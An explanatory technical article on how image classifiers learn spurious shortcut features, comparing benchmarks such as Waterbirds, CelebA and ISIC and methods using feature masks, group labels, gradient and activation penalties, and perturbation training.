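# Human feature annotations compared with group labels and annotation-free training against spurious correlations

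## Shortcut features, the benchmarks and the kinds of annotation

A shortcut feature, also called a spurious feature, is something in the input that predicts the label in a classifier's training data, is not part of the task, and stops predicting the label when the data change. In *MaskTune*, Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) give the example of cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green fields and most photographs of camels show desert, so an image classifier can tell the animals apart by the colour of the ground, but it then misclassifies a cow on sand. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, cite networks for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays that relied on hospital-specific metal tokens in the scans. The animal or the lung disease is the core feature, which determines the label in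 every setting of interest.

One way to stop a network from using a shortcut is to have people mark the pixels it must ignore in each image. These markings are called feature masks, and making them by hand is slow. Other methods use only a label for each image's subgroup, and a few aim to use only the class labels already in the training set. Whether masks are worth the extra work depends on what these other methods need in practice, and some need more than is commonly thought.

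### Why ordinary training picks up the background

Much of the evidence comes from Waterbirds, a set of composite photographs that *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced for studying spurious correlations. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land.

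Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It searches for the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss over the n training examples:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\mathrm{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

Here x is an image, y its class, and ℓ a loss that grows as the prediction gets worse. Every example has the same weight in the sum, and in 4,555 of the 4,795 training images the background matches the bird. A rule that used only the background would be right on 95% of these images and wrong on only 240. Backgrounds are also easier to learn. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues explain that when several solutions have nearly the same loss, the optimiser typically finds one that needs little capacity, and recognising the local colour or texture of grass takes less capacity than recognising an animal's appearance.

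Large networks, however, can fit the 240 exceptions as well. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, until it classified every training image correctly, including the rare combinations. On new images of the kind it handled worst, its accuracy was only 60.0%. So a network can reach zero training loss and still rely on the background, presumably because it has fitted the few exceptions one by one without learning a rule that covers them.

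The network does learn what waterbirds look like, but the background outweighs this when the two disagree. Kirichenko and colleagues trained ERM models on their own version of the data, with the same 95% correlation, and tested them on birds cut out and placed on plain grey. Worst-case accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%.

To see the failure one has to split the test set. A group is all the examples that share a class and a value of the shortcut feature, so two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. Waterbirds on land and landbirds on water are the minority groups: the shortcut points to the wrong class there, and such pictures are rare in training. Worst-group accuracy is the test accuracy on whichever group g the model f handles worst:

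$$\min_{g}\; P\big(f(x) = y \mid g\big)$$

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reports that ERM has an average accuracy of 97.3% on Waterbirds but an accuracy of 72.6% on the worst group, waterbirds photographed against land. The classifier would look excellent if judged only by its average accuracy.

Worst-group accuracy is much less stable than average accuracy. For the same network type on the same benchmark, Kirichenko and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 74.9% for ERM, while Sagawa and colleagues got 60.0% with standard settings, 21.3% with a strong penalty on large weights, and 6.7% when they stopped training early. Average accuracy stayed above 93% in all of these runs. A claim that a method beats ERM on the worst group is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whose ERM result was used and how that model was tuned.

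### Waterbirds

Sagawa and colleagues started from the Caltech-UCSD Birds collection (CUB), which gives the species and a pixel-level outline of the bird in each photograph. They labeled seabirds (such as albatrosses, gulls and puffins) and waterfowl (such as mallards and grebes) "waterbird" and all other birds "landbird". They used the outlines to cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a scene from Places, a collection of landscapes and interiors. The water scenes are oceans and natural lakes, and the land scenes are bamboo and broadleaf forests.

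*Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) lists 4,795 training, 1,199 validation and 5,794 test images in the set. The training images divide into 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. Kirichenko and colleagues list the same four sizes against the wrong groups; the assignment here follows the original construction, in which waterbirds on land are the smallest group.

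The validation and test sets are deliberately balanced, unlike the training set. Within each class, half the birds appear on water and half on land, because the rare groups would otherwise be too small to measure. A validation set with the training proportions would hold about 14 waterbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that this balancing is a convenience of a synthetic benchmark, and that tuning on a skewed validation set would probably be harder and noisier.

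The balanced test set also affects what "average accuracy" means. To compensate for the balancing, Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's test accuracy by that group's share of the training set, and later authors have done the same. Weighted this way, the four group accuracies that Liu and colleagues report for ERM average 97.3%. If every test image counted equally, the same network would score about 86%. Part of the gap between average and worst-group accuracy therefore comes from the choice of weights. The choice is sensible, because the weighted figure is what a developer would see on new data resembling the training set.

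Waterbirds is unusually well suited to a study of feature masks. Its images were made by cutting out birds and pasting them onto new backgrounds, so every image already has an outline of its bird, and the irrelevant region is the rest of the picture. The group labels need no extra annotation either, because whoever pastes the bird knows which background is behind it.

Some of the labels are wrong. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues found that some species with similar names were in the wrong class, so land birds were labelled as waterbirds. They also found that some scenes from Places already contained birds, so some pictures labelled "landbird" had a waterbird in the background. They corrected the classes and removed these pictures by hand. Their ERM model reached a worst-group accuracy of 80.8% on the corrected set, which they compare with 60% in the original study.

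That comparison overstates the benefit of the clean-up, since other researchers had reached 72.6% and 74.9% with ERM on the uncorrected images. Still, the gap between ERM and the best method with full group labels is smaller on the corrected set. On the original set, Liu and colleagues reported worst-group accuracy of 91.4% for that method, 19 points above ERM's 72.6%. On the corrected set, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues reported 89.3% for the same method, between eight and nine points above ERM. Some of the apparent reliance on backgrounds may have come from wrong labels, since even a few could matter in a training group of 56 images. Scores from the two versions should not be compared directly.

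### CelebA

CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs, each labelled with a list of yes-or-no attributes. Sagawa and colleagues used the attribute for blond hair as the class and the attribute "male" as the shortcut, and kept the official training, validation and test split. The training set has 162,770 photographs, of which 1,387 show blond men. Kirichenko and colleagues give the shares of the four groups as 44% non-blond women, 14% blond women, 41% non-blond men and 1% blond men.

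These shares make gender a lopsided shortcut. Only about 2% of the men are blond, so a male face is strong evidence for "not blond". About 24% of the women are blond, so "not blond" is still the more likely label for a woman. A network that used only gender would do best to label everyone "not blond", and it would be right 85% of the time. To do better it has to use hair, and gender then biases it against the label "blond" for men. The ERM results of Liu and colleagues are consistent with this. The model correctly classifies 89.1% of the blond women and 47.2% of the blond men, with an average accuracy of 95.6%.

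Both benchmarks also have a rare class, which is blond hair in CelebA (15% of the training examples) and waterbirds in Waterbirds (23%). Liu and colleagues suspect that this imbalance makes the rare class harder for ERM even when the shortcut predicts the correct label. The worst group in both benchmarks belongs to the rare class, so the shortcut does not explain all of its low accuracy.

In Waterbirds, an annotator can outline the bird and mark the rest of the image as irrelevant, but no outline separates gender from the rest of a face. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues point out that shortcut features may be part of the object itself, giving facial attributes as their example. An annotator could mark only the hair as relevant, but its length and cut can also indicate gender, so even a perfect mask would include part of the shortcut. The face benchmark's own annotations describe attributes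 of the whole image, such as "smiling" or "wearing lipstick", and do not mark regions.

### ISIC

The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) publishes photographs of skin lesions, and the task is to tell malignant lesions from benign ones. The shortcut occurs naturally in the data. Coloured patches that look like sticking plasters lie beside the lesion in about half of the benign images and in none of the malignant ones. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, prepared the version that later work on feature masks uses. They left out 2,247 images without a certain diagnosis and kept 21,654, of which 19,372 are benign and 2,282 malignant.

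Software generated the ISIC masks, although they are often described as human explanations. Rieger and colleagues used a standard algorithm to cut each image into segments of similar colour, then kept the segments whose mean colour differed strongly from what they call typical Caucasian skin tone. People contributed by noticing the patches and writing the rule. The rule works because the patches are bright plasters, which usually form their own segments. The reference colour would need to be changed for darker skin.

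The data contain another shortcut besides the patches. Doctors tend to lay a ruler next to a lesion they think is cancerous, and Rieger and colleagues found, in what they call a very rough count, some measuring device in 13% of the malignant images and 5% of the benign ones. Their networks learned to exploit this, including the one trained to ignore the patches, because a mask removes only the shortcut that someone has marked.

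*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) groups the lesions by class and by whether there is a patch beside them. This gives three groups rather than four, because no malignant lesion has a patch. The paper's ERM model correctly classifies 96.5% of the benign lesions with a patch, 79.6% of the malignant lesions, and 55.9% of the benign lesions without a patch. The last figure is little better than the 50% expected from random guessing between two classes.

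That worst group holds around 9,700 images, so unlike the worst groups in the bird and face data, it is not a minority. The rare case a doctor would fear most is a cancer with a plaster beside it, which a network relying on plasters would tend to classify as harmless. ISIC contains no such image, so accuracy measured on it cannot show how often that mistake would happen.

Studies on ISIC also differ in what they measure. Rieger and colleagues fine-tuned a large pretrained network and report, among other measures, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the network ranks a malignant image above a benign one. With ordinary training, the AUC was 0.93 on all test images and 0.87 on those without patches. Heo and colleagues trained a small network of four convolutional layers and report accuracy by group, so their figures cannot be compared directly with those of Rieger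 and colleagues.

The table below lists the groups. The counts cover only the training images for Waterbirds and CelebA, but the whole dataset for ISIC. Figures marked "about" are calculated from published percentages. The ERM accuracies come from Liu and colleagues for Waterbirds and CelebA, and from Heo and colleagues for ISIC.

| Benchmark | Group | Images | Test accuracy of ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
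| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 99.3% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 96.3% |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 73.3% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 72.6% |
| CelebA | Woman, not blond | about 72,000 | 95.1% |
| CelebA | Man, not blond | about 67,000 | 99.3% |
| CelebA | Woman, blond | about 23,000 | 89.1% |
| CelebA | Man, blond | 1,387 | 47.2% |
| ISIC | Benign, patch | about 9,700 | 96.5% |
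| ISIC | Benign, no patch | about 9,700 | 55.9% |
| ISIC | Malignant, no patch | 2,282 | 79.6% |
| ISIC | Malignant, patch | 0 | none to test |

### What each family of methods needs

The two kinds of annotation look similar formally. In the setting of Heo and colleagues, each training example is a triplet of an image, a class and a mask m, which has an entry for every input feature and marks the irrelevant ones with non-zero values. In the setting of Sagawa and colleagues, the third element is instead a group label g, which takes one of four values on Waterbirds. The model does not receive g at test time.

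A mask shows where the shortcut is in the image but not what it predicts, whereas a group label records the shortcut's value without its location, which is why it can handle gender on CelebA. Group labels can still help when they are somewhat wrong. In one experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the attribute "male" with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes. Group DRO, their training method that minimises the loss of the worst-off group, still reached 78.9% accuracy in the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% with the correct attribute and 37.8% for the comparable ERM model.

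Heo and colleagues call masks richer supervision than group labels and concede that comparing their mask-based methods with group DRO is unfair to group DRO. That is certainly true on ISIC, where a mask that marks a patch also shows that the image has one, which gives the group label. It is less clear on Waterbirds, where an outline of the bird doesn't show whether the background is lake or forest, so neither annotation contains the information in the other.

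The methods also differ in when they use their labels, which can be during training or when choosing the model. Choosing the learning rate, the strength of a penalty or when to stop training by worst-group accuracy requires group labels on the validation set, even if training used none.

| Family | Needed in training, beyond class labels | Needed to choose the model | Class labels only? |
|---|---|---|---|
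| Feature masks (Rieger and colleagues; Heo and colleagues) | A mask of the irrelevant region in each image that has one | Held-out data, with group labels if worst-group accuracy decides | No |
| Group DRO (Sagawa and colleagues) | A group label on every training image | Group labels on the validation set | No |
| Last-layer retraining, original form (Kirichenko and colleagues) | Group labels on a small set with equal numbers from each group | Group labels on the same small set | No |
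| Just Train Twice (Liu and colleagues) | Nothing | Group labels on the validation set | In training only |
| MaskTune (Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues) | Nothing | Nothing | Yes |

Group DRO and last-layer retraining both need annotation, although they are often presented as the low-effort alternative to feature annotation and may take less work. On CelebA, group DRO needs the shortcut labelled in all 162,770 training photographs. Last-layer retraining keeps the features of an ordinary ERM network and refits only the final linear layer, in its original form on data where the groups are equally large. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) states the same requirement. Assembling such a set requires knowing which group its images belong to.

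Researchers who work on group robustness already regard group labels as expensive. Liu and colleagues write that labelling a whole training set by group can be extremely expensive. To avoid this, they designed Just Train Twice, which gives extra weight to the examples that a first model got wrong. Their method still needs group labels for tuning, and they leave removing that need to future work. Kirichenko and colleagues describe a similar dependence on group labels in virtually the whole literature. MaskTune is an exception, since it needs no group labels for training or tuning. It hides the parts of each image that a trained network relied on most, then trains the network briefly on what is left.

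The benchmarks make this hard to see because their annotations took almost no effort to obtain. The outlines for Waterbirds came from CUB, CelebA had its gender attribute before anyone thought of it as a shortcut, and a colour rule produced the ISIC masks. Outside a benchmark, somebody has to discover the shortcut before anyone can annotate it with masks or group labels.

Heo and colleagues point out that methods that rebalance or reweight groups assume the training data contain enough examples in which the correlation varies, and that such examples may be missing in medical imaging. A developer can label every ISIC image by group and still have no images of malignant lesions with patches to upweight. But the developer can make masks of the patches using only the benign images.

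## Training with pixel masks by gradient penalties and perturbations

Once someone has marked the plasters in the skin images, training can either add a loss term that penalizes the network for relying on the marked pixels, or change those pixels and require the prediction to stay correct. Neither approach needs masks at test time.

### Penalising the input gradient

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, measured reliance by the input gradient, which is how fast the output changes when one pixel changes slightly and the rest of the image stays fixed. Their loss has three terms:

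$$L = \sum_{n}\sum_{k} -y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat{y}_{nk}\right)^{2} +\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss that ERM minimises, where y is 1 if image n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and ŷ is the probability that the network assigns to that class. The middle term uses the masks. A is 1 if pixel d of image n is marked irrelevant and 0 otherwise, so the term adds up the squared gradients at the marked pixels only, and λ₁ sets how much they count. The last term is a standard penalty on large weights θ.

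Ross and colleagues shrink the gradients at irrelevant pixels rather than enlarge them at relevant ones, because it is hard to specify in advance how large a relevant pixel's gradient should be. A network that is confident about an image can have small gradients even at pixels it relies on. They also penalize gradients at the marked pixels instead of deleting those pixels, because people draw imprecise masks and a soft penalty does less damage where a mask is wrong. An image without a mask adds nothing to the gradient penalty, so a developer can mask only part of the training set.

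The main test used Decoy-MNIST, a variant of the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. Each image has a small grey square in a random corner. In the training set, the square's brightness reveals the digit (it is 255 minus 25 times the digit), while in the test set it is random. A small network that reached 96% test accuracy on ordinary MNIST reached only 55% on this test set, despite a training accuracy of 99.6%. With the squares masked, Ross and colleagues recovered the accuracy seen on ordinary MNIST. The square's brightness matches the digit in every training image, so there is no minority group for another method to upweight. The task is otherwise easy, because the square sits apart from the digit and the mask covers the whole square.

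Choosing λ₁ is hard because a validation set usually contains the same shortcut as the training set, so models that use the shortcut score better on it. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms of the loss are about the same size. In their tests, an error of a factor of ten made little difference, but a much larger λ₁ outweighed the cross-entropy and left the network guessing at random. Unlike most tuning in this field, the rule needs no group labels.

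The same paper has a version without prepared masks. It trains a network, marks the pixels where the gradients are largest, trains another network with a penalty on those pixels, and repeats. On Decoy-MNIST, one repetition recovered the ordinary accuracy. By the last repetition, however, some networks had begun to use the squares again, so an expert still has to examine the models and choose one.

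### Why a zero gradient is not enough

How much the penalty achieves depends on the model. Take a logistic classifier with two inputs, a core feature x₁ and a shortcut x₂, each equal to +1 or −1. The classifier computes a score z and turns it into a probability p for the positive class:

$$z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose ordinary training produces w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 3. A positive example with both inputs at +1 has a score of 4 and p = 0.98. A positive example from the minority group, with x₁ = +1 and x₂ = −1, has a score of −2 and p = 0.12, so the classifier misclassifies it.

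The gradient of the score with respect to the shortcut is w₂ for every input. The penalty of Ross and colleagues uses the gradient of the summed log probabilities of both classes, which is (1 − 2p)w₂. Unless the classifier is exactly undecided on every training example, this gradient is zero on all of them only if w₂ is zero. The shortcut then has no effect on the score for any input, including inputs unlike the training data. With a finite λ₁, w₂ stays slightly above zero because the cross-entropy still pulls it upwards, but a developer can make it as small as desired.

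A deep network has no single weight for the shortcut, and its gradient varies from place to place. Suppose a network computes this score instead:

$$z = 4\sin\left(\frac{\pi x_2}{2}\right)$$

The score is 4 when the shortcut is +1 and −4 when it is −1, so the network ignores the core feature and relies on the shortcut alone. The score changes only between these two values, where there are no training examples, and its gradient is zero at both. The penalty is therefore zero on the whole training set, so a small penalty does not prove that the network has stopped using the shortcut.

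Heo and colleagues saw a milder form of this in a real three-layer network. They trained it on points in a plane, with the vertical coordinate as the shortcut, so a good decision boundary would consist of vertical lines. With the gradient penalty, the boundary was nearly vertical close to the training points but curved elsewhere. A strong penalty on the weights straightened it. This makes sense because a sufficiently smooth function cannot climb by 8 over a distance of 2, as the score in the example above must. But smoothness also limits how sharply the network can respond to the core feature.

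### Penalising something other than the gradient

#### The contribution of the marked region

One response is to penalise how much the marked region adds to the prediction. Rieger and colleagues do this in a method called contextual decomposition explanation penalisation (CDEP). It follows the marked pixels through the network layer by layer and splits the final class scores g(x) into two parts:

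$$g(x) = \beta(x) + \gamma(x)$$

Here β is the contribution of the marked region S, and γ is everything else. In the logistic example with both inputs at +1, the shortcut contributes 3 to the score and the core feature contributes 1. CDEP adds the following term to the cross-entropy, where e is the contribution that the user wants, normally zero for a shortcut:

$$\lambda\sum_i\sum_S \left\lVert \beta(x_{i,S}) - e_{i,S}\right\rVert_1$$

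A contribution can be large where the gradient is zero, so in principle this penalty would also catch the sine-shaped network if the decomposition is accurate.

CDEP can also deal with some shortcuts that have no separate location. Rieger and colleagues gave each digit class in MNIST its own colour and inverted the colours in the test set. No mask can separate the colour from the digit, since both occupy the same pixels. They penalised the contribution of single pixels, which carry colour but no shape, and did not penalise the contributions of groups of pixels. Test accuracy rose to 31.0%, compared with 0.2% for both ordinary training and the gradient penalty. Random guessing gives 10%, so the network learned a little about shape. On Decoy-MNIST, where the shortcut has a clear location, CDEP reached 97.2% and the gradient penalty 99.0%.

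Its best-known result is on the ISIC skin lesions. Rieger and colleagues retrained only the last layers of VGG-16, a large pretrained network. They report AUC and the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted cancers that are real with the share of real cancers that the network finds. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Training | AUC, all images | AUC, images without patches | F1, all images | F1, images without patches |
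|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary, patch images left out | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| CDEP | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

CDEP did best on every measure, but its lead over the second row, which leaves out the patch images, is small. Leaving out those images only requires knowing which ones have a patch, and a group label already gives that information. Locating the patches and penalising the model's reliance on them added 0.01 to the AUC and 0.02 to the F1 score. These gains are larger than the variation between runs, but modest for a method that needs pixel masks.

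The gradient penalty's poor result is weak evidence against it. Rieger and colleagues ran out of memory with that method and had to use batches of 16 images with a very low learning rate, and they could not search widely for better settings. In a later benchmark by Heo and colleagues, which used a small network without pretraining, the two methods performed about equally on the worst group of ISIC.

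#### Influence functions

The input gradient describes how a finished model responds when its input changes. Shao, Skryagin and colleagues, in *Right for Better Reasons*, argue that a penalty should also reflect how the training data shaped the model. They turn to influence functions, a tool from statistics that estimates how a fitted model would change if one training example were slightly different. The full calculation requires inverting a matrix of second derivatives with one row and column for every parameter. They replace that matrix with the identity, which leaves a sum of mixed derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels and the parameters. The penalty then multiplies this influence term by the input gradient at each marked pixel:

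$$\lambda\sum_n\sum_d \left(A_{nd}\; I^{\mathrm{influence}}_{nd}\; I^{\mathrm{gradient}}_{nd}\right)^2$$

Because the two terms are multiplied, this penalty is zero wherever the input gradient is zero, so it would also fail to penalize the sine-shaped network. Any advantage has to come from how it affects training, and Shao and colleagues report that test accuracy on Decoy-MNIST recovered in fewer passes through the data.

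Shao and colleagues also tested VGG-16 on photographs of horses and dogs from the PASCAL VOC 2007 collection, in which horse pictures often have a source tag in the corner. In one test they scrambled only the marked region, which contains the tag. Accuracy was 71% with ordinary training, 81% with the gradient penalty and 84% with the influence version. In another they scrambled everything except the marked region, so a network that no longer relied on the tag should do badly. Accuracy was 74% with ordinary training, 65% with the gradient penalty and 76% with the influence version. Shao and colleagues emphasise that their network did better with the animal than with the tag, but it could evidently still use the tag.

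On leaf images from a plant-disease task, the influence version did better on both tests. Accuracy on images showing only the background fell from 70% to 51%, about what the class proportions alone would give, and accuracy on images with a scrambled background rose from 50% to 62%.

#### Attributions inside a bounding box

Drawing a rectangle around an object takes less time than outlining it, but the rectangle also contains background. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, compared several losses for this kind of mask. Each can use any differentiable attribution method, of which the input gradient is only one. The mask M follows the opposite convention from A above, with 1 inside the box and 0 outside. Let a be the attribution of a pixel, a⁺ its positive part, and a hat mean division by the largest value in the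 image. For an image of H by W pixels, three of the losses are:

$$L_1 = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}\left|M_{hw}-\hat{a}^{+}_{hw}\right|$$

$$\mathrm{RRR}^{*} = \sum_{h,w}(1-M_{hw})\,\hat{a}_{hw}^{2}$$

$$\mathrm{Energy} = -\frac{\sum_{h,w}M_{hw}\,a^{+}_{hw}}{\sum_{h,w}a^{+}_{hw}}$$

The L₁ loss is lowest when every pixel in the box has the maximum attribution and every pixel outside has none. RRR*, which generalises the penalty of Ross and colleagues, depends only on the pixels outside the box. The Energy loss is the negative of the share of positive attribution that falls inside the box, so minimising it increases that share. Rao and colleagues also tried a per-pixel cross-entropy that rewards high attribution inside the box but does not penalise attribution outside it, so it is poorly suited to preventing shortcuts.

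An image with three pixels shows the difference. The first pixel is the object and the second is background, but both lie in the box. The third lies outside it. Suppose the attributions are 3, 1 and 1 at first, and 4, 0 and 0 after further training, so the network now relies only on the object.

| Loss | Attributions 3, 1, 1 | Attributions 4, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| L₁ | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| RRR* | 0.11 | 0 |
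| Energy | −0.80 | −1.00 |

The L₁ loss stays the same despite the improvement. The change to the pixel outside the box lowers it, but the change to the background pixel inside raises it by the same amount, because this loss is lower when that pixel is filled. The other two losses both fall.

On PASCAL VOC and the larger COCO collection, the Energy loss gave the highest share of attribution inside the boxes, and the L₁ loss gave the best overlap between heat map and box. Both results were expected, since each loss optimises something close to the measure it led on. The Energy loss also put more of the attribution inside the box on the object itself, a more informative result that Rao and colleagues could check because some test images had exact outlines. Improving the attributions often lowered accuracy slightly on these collections, where the test images contain the same helpful context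 as the training images. On a version of Waterbirds with complete correlation, training with boxes raised worst-group accuracy.

#### Activations in the deeper layers

The gradient at the input can also be small while deeper layers still respond to the shortcut. In *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals*, Zhang, Williams and Toni added text tags to the corners of chest X-rays, "ABC" for healthy lungs and "XYZ" for lungs with pneumonia. They trained networks with the gradient penalty and with the influence version, then examined the activations, the values each layer passes to the next. In an 18-layer network, the tags could reappear in the activations of deeper layers.

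Their remedy is to penalise these activations directly. A convolutional layer keeps the rough layout of the image, so the corner with the tag corresponds to a corner of the layer's activation map. Let T be the map of layer l, summed over the layer's channels, and D(M, l) the mask of the tag, shrunk to the size of that map. For L layers the penalty is:

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left\lVert D(M,l)\odot T^{l}\right\rVert_1$$

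The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Before shrinking the mask, Zhang and colleagues widen it by one pixel on each side, because an activation just outside the tag also depends on pixels within it. In large networks, they apply the penalty at a few evenly spaced layers. They also argue theoretically that pushing the relevant activations to zero removes the gradient of the marked pixels at those layers.

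Zhang and colleagues swapped the tags on the test X-rays to see whether the networks still used them. DenseNet-121 still depended on the tags when trained with the gradient penalty, as did VGG-16 when trained with the influence version. With the activation penalty, the swap barely affected any of the three tested networks, and their scores were close to those of networks trained on clean X-rays. On knee X-rays with similar tags, the two older penalties again left the networks sensitive to the tags, but the activation penalty did not. Zhang and colleagues chose the strength of every penalty using validation images with the tags reassigned. This is easy when the experimenter has pasted the tags in, but a hospital would have to edit its own images to do the same.

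### Training on altered pixels

A direct way to find out whether a prediction depends on some pixels is to change them. Heo and colleagues build this test into training. With a mask m that is 1 at the irrelevant pixels, they minimise the ordinary loss plus the worst loss that any allowed change ε to those pixels can produce:

$$\min_\theta \sum_n \left\{ \ell\big(f(x_n),y_n\big) + \mu \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty\le\kappa} \ell\big(f(x_n+\epsilon\odot m_n),y_n\big)\right\}$$

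The constant κ limits how much each pixel may change, and μ sets the weight of the second term. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a deep network, so Heo and colleagues compare three approximations.

**Avg-Ex** replaces the maximum with an average over J random changes, drawn from a normal distribution with variance σ²:

$$\frac{\mu}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\ell\big(f(x_n+\epsilon_j\odot m_n),y_n\big), \qquad \epsilon_j\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

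**PGD-Ex** searches for a bad change by projected gradient descent, a standard way of constructing adversarial examples. It moves the marked pixels in the direction that raises the loss, clips them back into the allowed range, and repeats. The training loss then uses the change ε* that the search has found:

$$\mu\,\ell\big(f(x_n+\epsilon^{*}_n\odot m_n),y_n\big)$$

Heo and colleagues used seven steps. The search can stop at a bad change that isn't the worst one, so it gives no guarantee.

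**IBP-Ex** uses interval bound propagation. It gives each marked pixel the whole interval from x − κ to x + κ and calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain the output. This yields a lower limit l and an upper limit u for the score of every class. The training loss uses the most pessimistic combination, the lower limit for the correct class and the upper limits for all others:

$$\tilde{f} = l\odot \bar{y} + u\odot(1-\bar{y})$$

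Here ȳ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. The guarantee holds for every change within the interval. But the ranges tend to become too wide to be useful in large networks, and Heo and colleagues advise using the method only for networks of fewer than about four layers.

In the logistic example, with both inputs at +1, weights of 1 and 3, and κ = 2, the shortcut can range from −1 to 3 and the score from −2 to 10. The loss is 0.02 on the original example and 2.13 in the worst case. Setting w₂ to zero makes both losses 0.31 and lowers their sum from 2.15 to 0.63, so training on the sum favours the classifier without the shortcut.

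The search also detects the sine-shaped network's reliance on the shortcut, provided κ allows changes large enough to reach the other values that the shortcut can take. With κ = 2, the search can move the shortcut from +1 to −1, where the score is −4. With κ = 0.1, it finds no score below 3.95, so the network looks robust.

### What the theory supports

Heo and colleagues prove two theorems to explain why gradient penalties need smoothing and perturbations need less of it. Both concern a regression problem with two inputs, the second of which is the shortcut. They model the unknown function f as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that gives a best estimate from data without training a network. The covariance between the function's values at two inputs is:

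$$k(x,\tilde{x})=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{2}\frac{(x_i-\tilde{x}_i)^2}{\theta_i^2}\right)$$

The length scale θᵢ is how far one has to move along an input before the function can change much, so long length scales mean smooth functions. The quantity 1/θᵢ² has a Gamma distribution with parameters a and b and mean a/b, so a small a/b means strong smoothing.

The theorem on gradient penalties assumes that the penalty has worked perfectly, so that the gradient with respect to the shortcut is zero at every training point. If the shortcut then changes by δ, the output changes as follows:

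$$f(x+[0,\delta]^{T})-f(x)\;\ge\;\frac{2\delta a}{b}\,\Theta\!\left(x_1^2x_2^6+\delta x_1^2x_2^5\right)$$

Θ denotes a quantity of the same order as the expression in brackets. The right-hand side grows with δ and a/b, so Heo and colleagues conclude that the output stays stable away from the training points only when a/b is small, meaning that smoothing is strong.

For training on perturbations they define a coverage C. Let 𝒳 be the set of all inputs and 𝒳̂ the inputs on which the trained function has a loss below some small threshold. C is the greatest distance, measured along the shortcut, from any input to the nearest one in 𝒳̂:

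$$C=\max_{x\in\mathcal{X}}\;\min_{\hat{x}\in\hat{\mathcal{X}}}\left|x_2-\hat{x}_2\right|$$

$$\left|f(x+[0,\delta]^{T})-f(x)\right|\;\le\;2C\,\frac{a}{b}\,\delta_{\max}f_{\max}$$

Here δ_max is the largest distance along the shortcut between an input and its nearest training point, and f_max is the largest value of the function. C is small when coverage is good, despite its name. If training keeps the loss low for every value of the shortcut, C is zero and the output cannot change, however rough the function is.

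The contrast between these results suggests more than they prove. The ratio a/b appears in both, so smoothing also helps perturbation training. Perturbations add a second way to make the bound small, through C, but the theorem does not show that any practical method achieves a small C. The lower bound for gradient penalties is also weaker than it looks. The factors hidden in Θ depend on the training labels and can be negative, in which case the inequality does not imply that the output changes. The proof also assumes that δ is much smaller than the distance to any training point. The bound is better read as a description of what governs the possible change than as proof that a large change must occur.

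With a Gaussian process, one could remove the problem by giving the shortcut its own long length scale and leaving the core feature alone. Heo and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that a deep network offers no such control, since a penalty on its weights smooths its response to all inputs together. They add a version for two-layer networks, in which the change in output is proportional to the size of the weights and the distance from the training point. That derivation uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which gives only an upper bound on the change, so it shows that small weights are enough to keep the output stable, but not that they are necessary.

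### When the irrelevant region is large

Perturbation training has its own weakness, and it appears when many pixels carry the shortcut. Heo and colleagues describe a linear regression with D irrelevant inputs, all exactly equal to the target y, and one core input that equals y plus noise of variance 1/K. A larger K means a more precise core feature. Avg-Ex adds random noise of variance 1 to each irrelevant input. The weights that fit best are then:

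$$w_{\mathrm{core}}=\frac{K}{K+D},\qquad w_{\mathrm{irrelevant}}=\frac{1}{K+D}\ \text{ each}$$

The formula is the same as for combining independent measurements, each weighted by its precision. The core input has precision K and each noisy irrelevant input has precision 1. With K = 10, the weights are as follows.

| Irrelevant inputs D | Weight of the core input | Total weight of the irrelevant inputs |
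|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 990 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

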